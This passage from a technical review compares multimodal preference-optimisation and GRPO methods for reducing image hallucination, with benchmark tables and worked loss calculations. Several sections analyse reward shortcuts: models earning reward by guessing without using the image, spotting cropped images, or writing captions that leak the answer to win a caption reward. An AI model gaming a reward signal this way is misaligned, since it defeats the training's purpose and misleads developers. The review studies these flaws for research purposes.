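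The anchor pushes the log-ratio of the chosen answer steadily upward, but doesn't force it to be positive, as Wang and colleagues say it does. With $\beta = 0.1$, the anchor's weight is 0.052 when the log-ratio is −1.0 and 0.045 when it is +2.0. In practice, the anchor works much like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer.

| Training of Bunny-3B | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | MMHal-Bench score |
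|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 2.11 |
| DPO | 44.3% | 2.28 |
| DPO and anchor | 40.3% | 2.36 |
| DPO and image term | 34.3% | 2.50 |
| All three (mDPO) | 27.0% | 2.96 |

The image term helps more than the anchor, and the two work best together. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object to 35.7%, compared with 49.0% for DPO.

About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from 12 questions that contain a false statement about the image. The average score on these was 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. Rejecting a false premise usually requires checking it against the image, so an image preference should produce this kind of improvement. But a model that had only become more likely to reject premises, whatever the image showed, would also score higher. On questions about attributes such as colour, Bunny's score fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and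 to 3.08 with mDPO.

The choice of rejected image matters a lot. When Wang and colleagues used a random photograph instead of a crop, the Object HalBench rate was 40.7%, no better than the 40.3% without an image term, although the MMHal-Bench score still reached 2.81. A kitchen description obviously doesn't fit a photograph of a beach, so the comparison teaches the model little about details. Crops also have a weakness, because the model might learn to recognise a cropped picture and lower the probability of any detailed answer to it, without checking whether the mugs are visible. The mDPO experiments do not rule this out.

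### Pointing to the wrong words

An image preference still treats the whole answer as a unit, so it doesn't tell the model which words were wrong. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, combine it with preferences at three levels of detail. The response level is ordinary DPO. The segment level gives extra weight to the passages that differ between the two answers, much as RLHF-V did. If $y_c$ is the changed part of an answer and $k$ is the extra weight, its score is

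$$\log \pi^{\text{seg}}(y \mid x, v) = \frac{1}{|y| + k\,|y_c|} \left( \sum_{y_t \in y} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, v) + k \sum_{y_t \in y_c} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, v) \right)$$

With $k = 1$, four changed tokens in a 20-token answer account for a third of the weight instead of a fifth. Dividing by the total weight keeps long answers from having an advantage.

The token-level term uses the KL divergence to compare the model's probabilities with the reference model's at every step of both answers. Minimising this term as printed would push the model away from the reference on rejected answers. Zou and colleagues use the same formula but describe it as keeping the model close to the reference, so the printed sign may be a mistake.

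On Object HalBench, CHiP reduced hallucination relative to DPO by 52.7% for Muffin-13B and 55.5% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. The share of Muffin's descriptions that contained an invented object was 13.1% after DPO and 6.2% after CHiP, and LLaVA's was 11.0% and 4.9%, a difference of six or seven descriptions per hundred. The difference was smaller on MMHal-Bench, where LLaVA's hallucination rate was 43.8% after DPO and 39.6% after CHiP, or about four answers out of 96. Experts who compared the two LLaVA versions' answers on that benchmark rated 63.5% of them equal and preferred CHiP's in most of the rest.

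Fu and colleagues also trained LLaVA with some of the terms removed. Adding only the image term to DPO lowered the Object HalBench rate from 11.0% to 9.8%, and adding only the segment and token terms lowered it to 9.2%. Adding all three lowered it to 4.9%. The image term was much less effective on its own than in the mDPO experiment. One likely reason is that CHiP used 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V's dataset, where human corrections already mark the errors precisely.

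CHiP creates the rejected image by adding a moderate amount of random noise to the original. Using a crop instead worked nearly as well (5.8%), but an entirely black image (9.4%) and a random photograph (10.9%) did worse. As with mDPO, training worked best when the two images still had something in common.

### Does changing the image break the derivation?

In the derivation of DPO, the term $\beta \log Z(x, v)$ cancels because both answers belong to the same image. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that it doesn't cancel when the image changes. Substituting the rewards correctly gives a margin with an extra constant:

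$$\beta\, \ell(y_w, v) - \beta\, \ell(y_w, \tilde v) + c, \qquad c = \beta \log Z(x, v) - \beta \log Z(x, \tilde v)$$

mDPO and CHiP both leave out $c$. It does not depend on the parameters in training, so leaving it out changes how strongly a pair counts but not the direction of the update. If the rest of the margin is zero, the pair's weight is proportional to 0.50 without the constant. It would be 0.12 if $c$ were 2 and 0.88 if $c$ were −2. $Z$ is larger when the reference model already tends to give good answers, which is more likely with a clear image than with a damaged one. So these methods probably train harder on many pairs than the derivation would justify.

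The algebra is right, but it isn't a reason to abandon image preferences. Developers can add a useful training signal to DPO without deriving it from DPO's reward, and mDPO's results don't depend on the derivation.

The proposed alternative, SymMPO, avoids the problem by comparing answers again. It pairs each image $v$ with the most similar other photograph in the dataset, $v'$, and gives each its own good answer, $y$ and $y'$. Each answer is then the chosen one for its own image and the rejected one for the other:

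$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y, v) - \beta\,\ell(y', v)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y', v') - \beta\,\ell(y, v')\big)$$

Both comparisons keep the image fixed, so $Z$ cancels. The design also prevents the model from succeeding on wording alone. Suppose that training gives $y$ a log-ratio of +2.0 and $y'$ one of −3.0 with either image. The margins are +0.5 and −0.5, and the losses are 0.47 and 0.97, which total 1.45 (summed before rounding). With no preference at all, the total would be 1.39. A preference that ignores the image can never do better than that, so the model has to use the image to reduce the loss further. Both photographs are undamaged, so it cannot succeed just by recognising a crop or noise.

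SymMPO also keeps the ordinary DPO loss, where the shortcut still works. It adds an anchor for both answers and a small penalty when the two margins differ in size. The drawback is that the second image in each pair needs its own good answer. Liu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model caption each image. A text model, DeepSeek-V3, then used only the caption to separate true claims from false ones and write the answers, so any error in the caption could pass into the training data.

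### Enlarging the relevant part of the picture

Random crops and noise are applied without regard to the question. If the user asks how many mugs are on the table, a crop may remove the window and leave both mugs in place. Zou and colleagues address this with Oriented Pickup Preference Optimization (OPPO), which uses the model's own attention to find the part of the image that matters for the question.

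Zou and colleagues started from examples in which the model attended to the right part of the image and still gave the wrong answer. Stretching the image to enlarge the attended region raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, from 49.3% to 58.1%. They conclude that models often perceive the evidence but give it too little weight. But enlarging small print also gives the encoder more pixels of text, so the gain could just as well come from better perception.

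OPPO trains on three versions of each image: the enlarged one $v^+$, the original $v$ and a noisy one $v^-$. The good answer should become more likely as the evidence gets clearer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{views}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_1[\ell(y_w, v^+) - \ell(y_w, v)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta_2[\ell(y_w, v) - \ell(y_w, v^-)]\big)$$

The original image is the worse view in one comparison and the better view in the other. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, its two effects cancel at the start of training, so the term raises the answer's probability with the enlarged image and lowers it with the noisy one. Any direct training signal for the original image, the only version a user will supply, has to come from the DPO loss and a segment term like CHiP's.

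On LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the full method reduced the Object HalBench hallucination rate from 11.3% to 4.3%. The rate was 9.0% without the three-view term and 7.5% when Zou and colleagues deliberately enlarged the wrong regions. The full benefit therefore depends on enlarging the right regions, although some of the gain comes simply from having different views.

### Models that also hear

Omni-modal models take sound as well as text and pictures, which creates another kind of error. Given a silent video of a dog, a model might report barking. Training it to rely more on the picture could make this worse. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) reports that most omni-modal models already favour visual input, and that hallucinations coincide with an unusual rise in the model's estimated preference for the interfering input.

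*OmniDPO* (2025) extended preference pairs to video and audio, using a dataset of about 10,000 examples, so that answers would depend on both. *MoD-DPO* (2026) also requires answers to ignore changes in the irrelevant input, so the answer to a question about sound should change when the audio changes but not when only the video is damaged. mDPO's image term lacks this requirement and rewards sensitivity to the image whatever the question is about. MoD-DPO also penalises answers that the model could have produced from the text alone. *MoD-DPO* reports fewer hallucinations than earlier preference methods on several audiovisual benchmarks, with similar training budgets.

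### Do these methods beat ordinary DPO?

Liu and colleagues compared DPO, mDPO and SymMPO fairly by training the same model on the same 21,400 image-and-question pairs with identical settings. They did not include CHiP.

| Base model | Training | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | MMHal-Bench score | Accuracy on AMBER's questions | HallusionBench question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
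| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 56.5% | 2.26 | 71.8% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 12.9% | 2.44 | 71.3% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 19.9% | 2.71 | 80.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SymMPO | 19.5% | 2.89 | 82.6% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 51.2% | 2.16 | 71.3% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DPO | 15.4% | 2.65 | 69.2% | 10.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | mDPO | 20.9% | 2.93 | 83.8% | 9.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | SymMPO | 20.4% | 3.01 | 84.9% | 10.5% |

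The methods with image comparisons did better at answering questions, by a wide margin on AMBER. But ordinary DPO produced the fewest invented objects in descriptions, on the same benchmark as CHiP's main result. Liu and colleagues suggest that their captions are unreliable about fine details, which matters more for long descriptions. This doesn't explain why DPO invented fewer objects, since it used answers made from the same captions. The anchor may be responsible, because it raises the probability of everything in a chosen answer, including any false details, while DPO only has to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

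HallusionBench's question pairs with edited images come closest to testing what an image preference should improve. On these pairs, mDPO did slightly worse than DPO, and SymMPO did about the same. Zou and colleagues tested DPO, mDPO, CHiP and OPPO on three base models, and no method beat DPO on this measure by more than 0.4 points. Fu and colleagues report larger leads for CHiP, of 1.3 and 1.7 points. SymMPO did raise overall accuracy on HallusionBench by four to five points over DPO. Still, the evidence that these methods make models invent less is much stronger than the evidence that they make answers follow changes in the image.

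Some of the improvement comes from models describing less of the image. Neither the mDPO nor the SymMPO paper reports the length of answers, but AMBER measures coverage, the share of real objects that an answer mentions. For Bunny, mDPO reduced coverage from 75.6% to 67.4% and halved the share of mentioned objects that were invented, from 9.8% to 4.9%. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, CHiP reduced coverage from 61.0% to 57.8%. The loss of coverage is modest compared with the drop in invented objects, but omitting only the lowest-confidence objects would produce the same pattern. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO did not reduce coverage.

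Most of these results come from the LLaVA family and other models of its generation. Zou and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where every method achieved much less. Its Object HalBench rate was 40.7% before training, 38.5% after DPO, 39.2% after mDPO, 37.2% after CHiP and 35.8% after OPPO. (Their comparison on LLaVA-1.5 is harder to trust. Several of the mDPO figures are identical to those that Wang and colleagues published for a model trained on different data.)

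General ability was mostly preserved on standard tests. CHiP changed LLaVA's scores on six of these tests by at most 1.3 points, and five of the six scores rose. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, models trained with each of the four methods scored within a point of the original model on MMBench and MMMU, two broad multiple-choice benchmarks.

However, preference training made the model worse at reading damaged documents. On KIE-HVQA, which uses blurred or partly covered documents such as identity cards and invoices, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 29.0% with DPO, 27.8% with mDPO, 28.4% with CHiP and 31.6% with OPPO. Zou and colleagues call the effect "mild" and attribute part of it to the benchmark's long instructions, which they think a 7-billion-parameter model follows less well after such training. But accuracy fell by more than a quarter with every method, and a misread digit in these documents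 can matter more than an invented object.

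## What does GRPO teach when only the final answer is rewarded?

Preference optimisation needs a person or a model to decide which of two answers is better. With a verifiable reward, a rule scores each answer, usually giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most published reinforcement learning on images uses this kind of reward, usually on mathematics problems with diagrams. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a text-only mathematics model.

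A model that reads a diagram correctly gets the same reward as one that misreads it and guesses the right answer. A rising reward therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to read diagrams more accurately.

### One training step

GRPO repeats four steps for each question:

1. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to the same question $x$ about the same image $v$.
2. A rule scores each rollout. Rollout $i$ gets the score $r_i$.
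3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, $A_i$.
4. An update makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

For a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1, \ldots, y_G$, the advantage and the objective are

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

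$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t}, x, v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t}, x, v)}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the rollout, so it starts at 1. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipped term gives no incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% in a good rollout, or to lower it by more than 20% in a bad one. The KL term is the same kind of penalty as in the derivation of DPO.

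PPO, the older algorithm, estimates the expected score with a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, while the image experiments below mostly use five.

If every rollout in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, give the chance that a group contains both kinds of answer. If each rollout is correct with probability $p$, it is

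$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts and a 25% success rate, 90% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. At a 1% success rate, only 8% do. The InternVL3.5 team chose questions that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time, which keeps most groups useful.

*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) applied GRPO to the 4- and 8-billion-parameter thinking versions of Qwen3-VL on spatial reasoning problems that the models rarely solved from plain images. When the problems were given as text, training raised accuracy by about three points. With plain images, accuracy went from 1.4% to 0.8% for the smaller model and from 0.2% to 0.4% for the larger. With text symbols added to the images, the same training raised accuracy to 5.2% and 5.8%. The smaller model also started at 1.4% with the annotated images, so a low initial success rate cannot fully explain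 why training on plain images failed.

### How GRPO differs from DPO

DPO usually learns from preference pairs collected before training began. GRPO samples its rollouts from the current model, so they contain the mistakes the model makes now. This avoids training on answers that the model would almost never write.

*DeepSeekMath* has some evidence that fresh answers help. It compared two simpler methods that train a model to imitate correct answers, one using answers from the starting model and the other using answers from the model as it trained. The two did about equally well at first, but the second was clearly ahead later. The test supports the principle, but it used a text model with 1.3 billion parameters and did not involve images.

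DPO and GRPO also differ in the source of the training signal. DPO needs a judgement between two answers, whereas GRPO can use a rule. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, but most of the work on images has dropped it. A typical rule gives half the reward for a correct answer and half for using the required format. Elegant phrasing cannot raise the score under such a rule, as it might with a judge, but the rule works only for questions with a checkable answer and so cannot score, for example, a free description of a kitchen.

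Some reward rules give partial credit. In *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model to draw a box around an object and reward it according to how much its box overlaps the correct one. Four boxes with overlaps of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% would get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the model can learn from a group in which no answer is exactly right. It can't learn from such a group when a mathematics problem is scored only as right or wrong.

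### A lucky guess and an arithmetic slip

Suppose an image shows a rectangle with sides marked 6 and 8, and the question asks for the length of the diagonal. Two of eight rollouts give the correct answer, 10. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

In one of the correct rollouts, the model misread the 8 as a 3 and then guessed 10, because textbook rectangles with a side of 6 often have a diagonal of 10. In one of the wrong rollouts, it read both sides correctly but added 36 and 64 to get 110, and answered 10.5.

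GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. This makes the whole lucky rollout more likely, including the misread 3, and the whole unlucky one less likely, including the correctly read 6 and 8. The lucky rollout also counts three times as much as the unlucky one. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", in which the model may unlearn correct perception because the reasoning that followed it went wrong.

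The net effect also depends on the other six rollouts. Suppose the second correct rollout read the 8 properly and the five remaining wrong ones all misread it. The advantages then sum to 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15 for the correct reading and 1.73 − 5 × 0.58 = −1.15 for the misreadings (calculated before rounding). Despite the lucky guess, the eight rollouts together reinforce reading the figure correctly.

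If three of the six wrong rollouts read the 8 correctly and three misread it, both totals are zero, and the model learns nothing about reading the figure. On average, then, GRPO reinforces correct perception only to the extent that such perception makes a correct answer more likely. If the model can guess the answer just as often without the figure, GRPO does not train it to read the figure.

*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) tested how closely rewards follow perception by having Qwen3.8-27B judge whether each rollout had identified the relevant visual information. Across groups of 12 rollouts, the share that had done so had a correlation of 0.43 with the share that had a positive advantage. Some of the mismatch may come from how advantages are calculated. If all 12 answers are correct, none of them has a positive advantage, however well the model read the image. The judge can also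 misread images.

Wrong answers often go wrong at only a few tokens. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) looked for tokens in wrong answers that were statistically unlike those in correct ones, and human evaluators confirmed that these tokens had triggered the failures. GRPO penalises all the other tokens in the answer just as strongly. *ASTERISM* (2026) reports a related problem in tasks with several images, where the final-answer reward reinforces a shortcut that uses only one of them.

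*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each step of an answer. For images, this would require a judge that can check whether each step describes the picture correctly.

### Training with the wrong pictures

If final-answer rewards mainly teach reasoning, training should still help when the images are useless. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested this with an approach that they call Hallucination-as-Cue. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 2,100 training problems of Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams. Each model went through GRPO in four separate versions:

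- with the normal images;
- with a blank image in place of every diagram;
- with a random image from the dataset in place of each diagram;
- with the normal images but without the conditions and the question in the text. Many diagrams still showed lengths, angles or a question mark at the unknown value.

All versions used five rollouts per question and the same scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on four other mathematics benchmarks, with the proper images and text.

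| Model | Training | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | WeMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 18.2% | 34.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% | 39.7% |
| 3B | Normal images | 22.7% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 60.1% | 44.7% |
| 3B | Blank images | 21.0% | 35.1% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 42.3% |
| 3B | Random images | 20.9% | 35.8% | 58.0% | 55.2% | 42.5% |
| 3B | Text removed | 20.0% | 35.5% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 42.3% |
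| 7B | None | 27.7% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 63.7% | 50.9% |
| 7B | Normal images | 28.1% | 47.6% | 70.0% | 68.4% | 53.5% |
| 7B | Blank images | 28.4% | 48.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| 7B | Random images | 27.3% | 49.9% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 54.2% |
| 7B | Text removed | 26.8% | 49.4% | 70.1% | 67.8% | 53.5% |

GRPO training with blank images improved the 3B model by 2.5 points, half the 5.0-point gain from normal images. The 7B model gained almost as much from blank images (2.3 points) as from normal ones (2.6), and it gained more from random images (3.3).

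A model can learn from a problem whose diagram is missing because it sometimes gets the answer right anyway. On Geometry3K with blank images, the untrained 7B model was right 9.7% of the time and the 3B model 7.6%. At those rates, up to 40% of the 7B model's groups of five rollouts, and up to 33% of the 3B model's, would contain both right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small share of the successful rollouts reason correctly from the text, and that GRPO reinforces this reasoning. They think the larger model benefits more because it produces more successful rollouts and learns more from them.

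### How strong is this result?

The 3B result shows that images matter in training, since half of the gain disappeared without them. It is more surprising that the 7B model did about equally well with and without images, but training with normal images had added only 2.6 points, a much smaller gain than the 3B model's.

The apparent advantage of random images is probably noise. It averages 0.7 points, and Zhang and colleagues report only one score per condition, without repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance. The MathVista test has about 1,000 questions, so the 1.4-point lead there is about 14 answers. On MathVision, the model trained with random images scored slightly below the untrained one.

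The trained models also clearly use images when they answer. With blank images at test time, the average score of the normally trained 7B model fell 22.8 points, from 53.5% to 30.7%. The untrained 7B model lost 21.7 points, and the one trained on blank images lost 21.6. The 3B models lost 18.6 points after normal training, 15.9 without training and 16.8 after training on blank images. Normal training therefore made both models slightly more dependent on the images, while training on blank images had little or no such effect. The differences are small, but they suggest that the models learned something from the real images.

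MathVerse presents the same problems in several versions, moving information step by step from the text to the diagram. Normal GRPO training improved the 7B model by 4.95 points (39 of 788 questions) on the "text dominant" version and by 1.65 points (13 questions) on the "vision dominant" one. This fits the view that GRPO mostly improved reasoning with the text.

The breakdown is hard to reconcile with the overall MathVerse scores, though. Normal training scored higher than blank-image training on all four versions in the breakdown, but 1.3 points lower overall. The breakdown omits the MathVerse version in which the question itself is part of the image. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, blank-image training must have had a large lead on that version, which would be very strange for a model trained without pictures.

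Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other training sets. On MMR1-V0, a set of 7,000 varied problems in visual mathematics, blank-image training kept 83% of the gain from normal training for the 3B model and 88% for the 7B model. The questions in CLEVR are about scenes of simple shapes and depend heavily on the picture. Blank-image training on CLEVR still raised the average mathematics score by 2.5 points for the 3B model and 1.5 points for the 7B model, compared with 3.5 and 1.0 points for normal training.

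The scores reported for the CLEVR experiment are for the four mathematics benchmarks, not for CLEVR itself. They show that practice at producing answers can transfer to mathematics, but not that a model can learn to count objects from blank images. None of the experiments measured how often the models hallucinated when shown ordinary photographs.

### Repeated runs, and tasks that need the picture

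In the most useful check, Ye and colleagues trained the same two models with GRPO on Geometry3K under four conditions, using real images, plain grey images, written captions or no images. They repeated each condition three times for the 3B model. They tested the models on 601 held-out Geometry3K questions with the real diagrams.

The 3B model started at 17.5% and gained 23.8 points from training with real images, 17.1 with captions, 13.7 with no images and 12.5 with grey images. Grey images therefore gave 52% of the full gain, close to the half that Zhang and colleagues found with blank images. This share ranged from 48% to 55% across the three runs. The 7B model gained 24.8 points with real images and 19.3 with grey ones, or 78% of the full gain (95% interval 64% to 92%). This confirms that the larger model can learn a lot without real images, but it doesn't show that they make no difference.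 Each condition had only one run at this size, so the interval reflects chance in the choice of questions but not variation between training runs.

Some of this improvement might come from learning to give a readable final answer, which requires no images. The untrained 3B model failed to give one on 104 questions. But on the other 497, training with grey images still gave 51% of the full gain.

*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take sound and video. Training on text alone improved audiovisual reasoning more than training on audio and video did, and took less computation. A smaller amount of reinforcement learning on real audio and video then restored perception, which suggests that the text-only stage had weakened it.

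Ye and colleagues also tested what the 3B model had learned from Geometry3K. They gave it pairs of plots with the same question but different answers, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. When an arrow marked the point to read, accuracy rose by 14.3 points after training on real images and by 13.8 after training on grey ones. Even training on real images taught the model very little about finding things. When the question only named the point, so the model had to find it, accuracy rose by 1.8 points with real images and fell by 2.8 with grey ones.

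This was worse in two much longer runs of 400 steps with real images. Accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. The decline cannot be attributed to length alone, because these runs also trained the vision encoder, which was frozen in the shorter runs, and used different data and a different reward.

In the most informative experiment, Ye and colleagues changed the task. They drew coordinate plots with many labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Moving that point sideways changes the answer without changing the question. Without the image, the untrained 7B model was right in 0.3% of attempts, so guessing hardly ever earned the reward for correctness.

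With this task, ordinary GRPO taught the model to look for the right point. The model trained on plots with 8 or 12 points, and its accuracy on new plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. When it trained on grey images instead, its accuracy had not improved after 30 steps. Four repetitions of this comparison gave nearly the same difference.

In another version, Ye and colleagues kept the real plots but added a written caption to each prompt, from which the model could often work out the answer. Rewards during training were as high as before, but when they tested the model on images without captions, it gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 after training without captions. Including an image in the prompt does not ensure that the model learns to use it if the model can earn the reward some other way.

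Training only on plots lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%, with most of the drop on multiple-choice items. A mixture with one third plots avoided this loss and still gave more than 80% of the improvement at finding points, although each mixture had only one run. Coordinate plots are also much tidier than photographs, where it is harder to be sure that a question needs the image. Moonshot AI similarly trained Kimi K2.5 on tasks that the model could not solve without the image.

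### What changes inside the model

In the plot experiment, the vision encoder and connector stayed frozen, so a given picture produced the same image tokens before and after training, but the language model learned to use them better.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, looked for a similar change in three families of models with public training recipes. They compared each model's scores on three measures after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The vision score counts questions the model gets right with the image but wrong with a black image. The "vision-to-reasoning" score counts mathematics questions it gets right both with the image and with a written description instead. The reasoning score is accuracy on text-only mathematics.

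| Recipe | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Text reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Only the vision-to-reasoning score rose in all three. The vision score falls when a model gets better at guessing without the image, even if its perception is unchanged, so the two declines don't show that reinforcement learning damaged perception.

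The models also gave more attention to image tokens while reasoning, mainly in the middle and late layers. Li and colleagues compared the model with its own version after supervised fine-tuning, which may have already reduced attention to the image. The increase may therefore be consistent with the earlier finding that reasoning models attend less to images than their base models do.

When Li and colleagues froze the late layers during reinforcement learning, the vision-to-reasoning score still rose from 21 to 27, compared with 29 for full training, and the reasoning score rose from 26 to 34, the same as with full training. These results don't support their further claim that the gains depend on changes in the late layers.

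The broader idea that the encoder changes little has better support. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, studied models trained to act in four simulated environments. They used probes to read visual facts from the models' activations. Probe accuracy stayed about the same on the vision encoder and improved on the language model's layers.

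*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the encoder. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with GRPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO version scored 3.4 points higher on tasks that depend mainly on vision and 4.3 points higher on reading text and charts. Its encoder, tested without the language model, was also 1.9 points better at classifying photographs. This is good evidence that GRPO can leave a model with better visual skills than supervised fine-tuning does. But the paper compares two trained models, so part of the difference could come from damage done by supervised fine-tuning. It also has no version trained on blank images, so it cannot show how much the GRPO model learned from the pictures.

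## Can reinforcement learning reward seeing itself?

A reward for the final answer reinforces accurate perception only when that perception makes a correct answer more likely. Several groups have therefore tried to train perception more directly. Some use questions whose answer is a bounding box or a count. Others check what the model writes about the image, or change the GRPO objective to favour answers that depend on the image.

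The case for rewarding perception rests largely on error counts. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on about 39,000 visual reasoning problems, then read 200 of its wrong answers from four benchmarks. They attributed 67% of the errors to perception, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a triangle, and the rest to faulty inference, bad arithmetic or a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, used GPT-5 to classify the errors of Vision-R1, another open reasoning model. GPT-5 attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic.

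Perceptual errors can become a larger share of a model's errors without its perception getting worse. If a model makes 50 perceptual errors and 50 others, and training halves the others, the perceptual share rises from 50% to 67%. Wang and colleagues do not break down the untrained model's errors by type, so their figure shows where a GRPO-trained model still fails but does not show that GRPO made its perception worse.

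### Questions with a visual answer

The simplest approach is to ask the model for something it can get only from the picture and that a rule can check, such as the number of mugs, the position of a point, or a box around the laptop. GRPO stays the same. Perception-R1, a baseline in Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, works this way.

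For boxes, the usual rule divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. If the correct box measures 10 by 10 units and the model draws a box of the same size two units too far to the right, they share 80 units and cover 120, so the reward is 0.67. A box around an entire 100-by-100 picture would get 0.01. A rule that only measured how much of the object lies inside the box would give the picture-sized box the full reward, so the model would have no reason to draw a tighter one.

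Counts are easier to guess. If 40% of the training pictures show two mugs, a model that always answers "two" gets 40% of the reward without using the image. Ye and colleagues' coordinate plots avoided this problem, but training on plots alone weakened other visual skills. Tasks like these train the skill they test, but a rule can't check most sentences in a description of a kitchen because there is no box or number to compare them with.

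### Captions that a text model can use

Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Ground What You See*, score the model's own description of the picture:

1. The model first plans which parts of the image matter, then writes a caption of those parts, then reasons and answers.
2. A separate language model, which never sees the image, receives only the caption and the question.
3. If that model answers correctly, the rollout earns a caption reward in addition to the reward for its own answer.

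For "How many mugs are on the table?", the caption "a kitchen table with crockery and a laptop" gets no reward, because the text model can't infer the number of mugs from it. The caption "Two red mugs stand to the left of a closed laptop" does get the reward. This rewards the captioning model for including the relevant details and getting them right.

The full method has two further parts. One trains only on questions where the model's trial answers vary a lot in reward, and the other limits how strongly an update on one example disturbs unrelated ones. Pan and colleagues tested each part by removing it. Without the caption reward, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 88.7 to 86.6 on POPE and from 50.8 to 48.6 on VideoHallucer, a video hallucination test. Ordinary GRPO scored 83.6 and 42.3. The full method therefore leads GRPO by about five points on POPE and more than eight on VideoHallucer,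 and the caption reward accounts for about two points of each lead.

The second step is weak because the text model does not receive the picture, so it cannot check the caption against it. In the previous section's example, the rectangle had sides 6 and 8, and one rollout misread the 8 as a 3 but guessed the right diagonal. The caption "a rectangle with sides 6 and 3 and a diagonal marked 10" would lead the text model to the correct answer and earn full reward, although the figure shows no such mark. Training would then reinforce a visual hallucination because it led to the correct answer.

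Pan and colleagues describe no safeguard against captions that state the answer. Their plot of the two rewards during training shows that, on questions of medium difficulty, the caption reward starts low and gradually approaches the answer reward. They take this as evidence that better captions support better answers, which may well be true, but captions that leaked the answer would produce the same curves. Having the model write its caption before it sees the question would make leaking harder, but the caption would then have to cover everything in the picture.

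### True or false, partway through the reasoning

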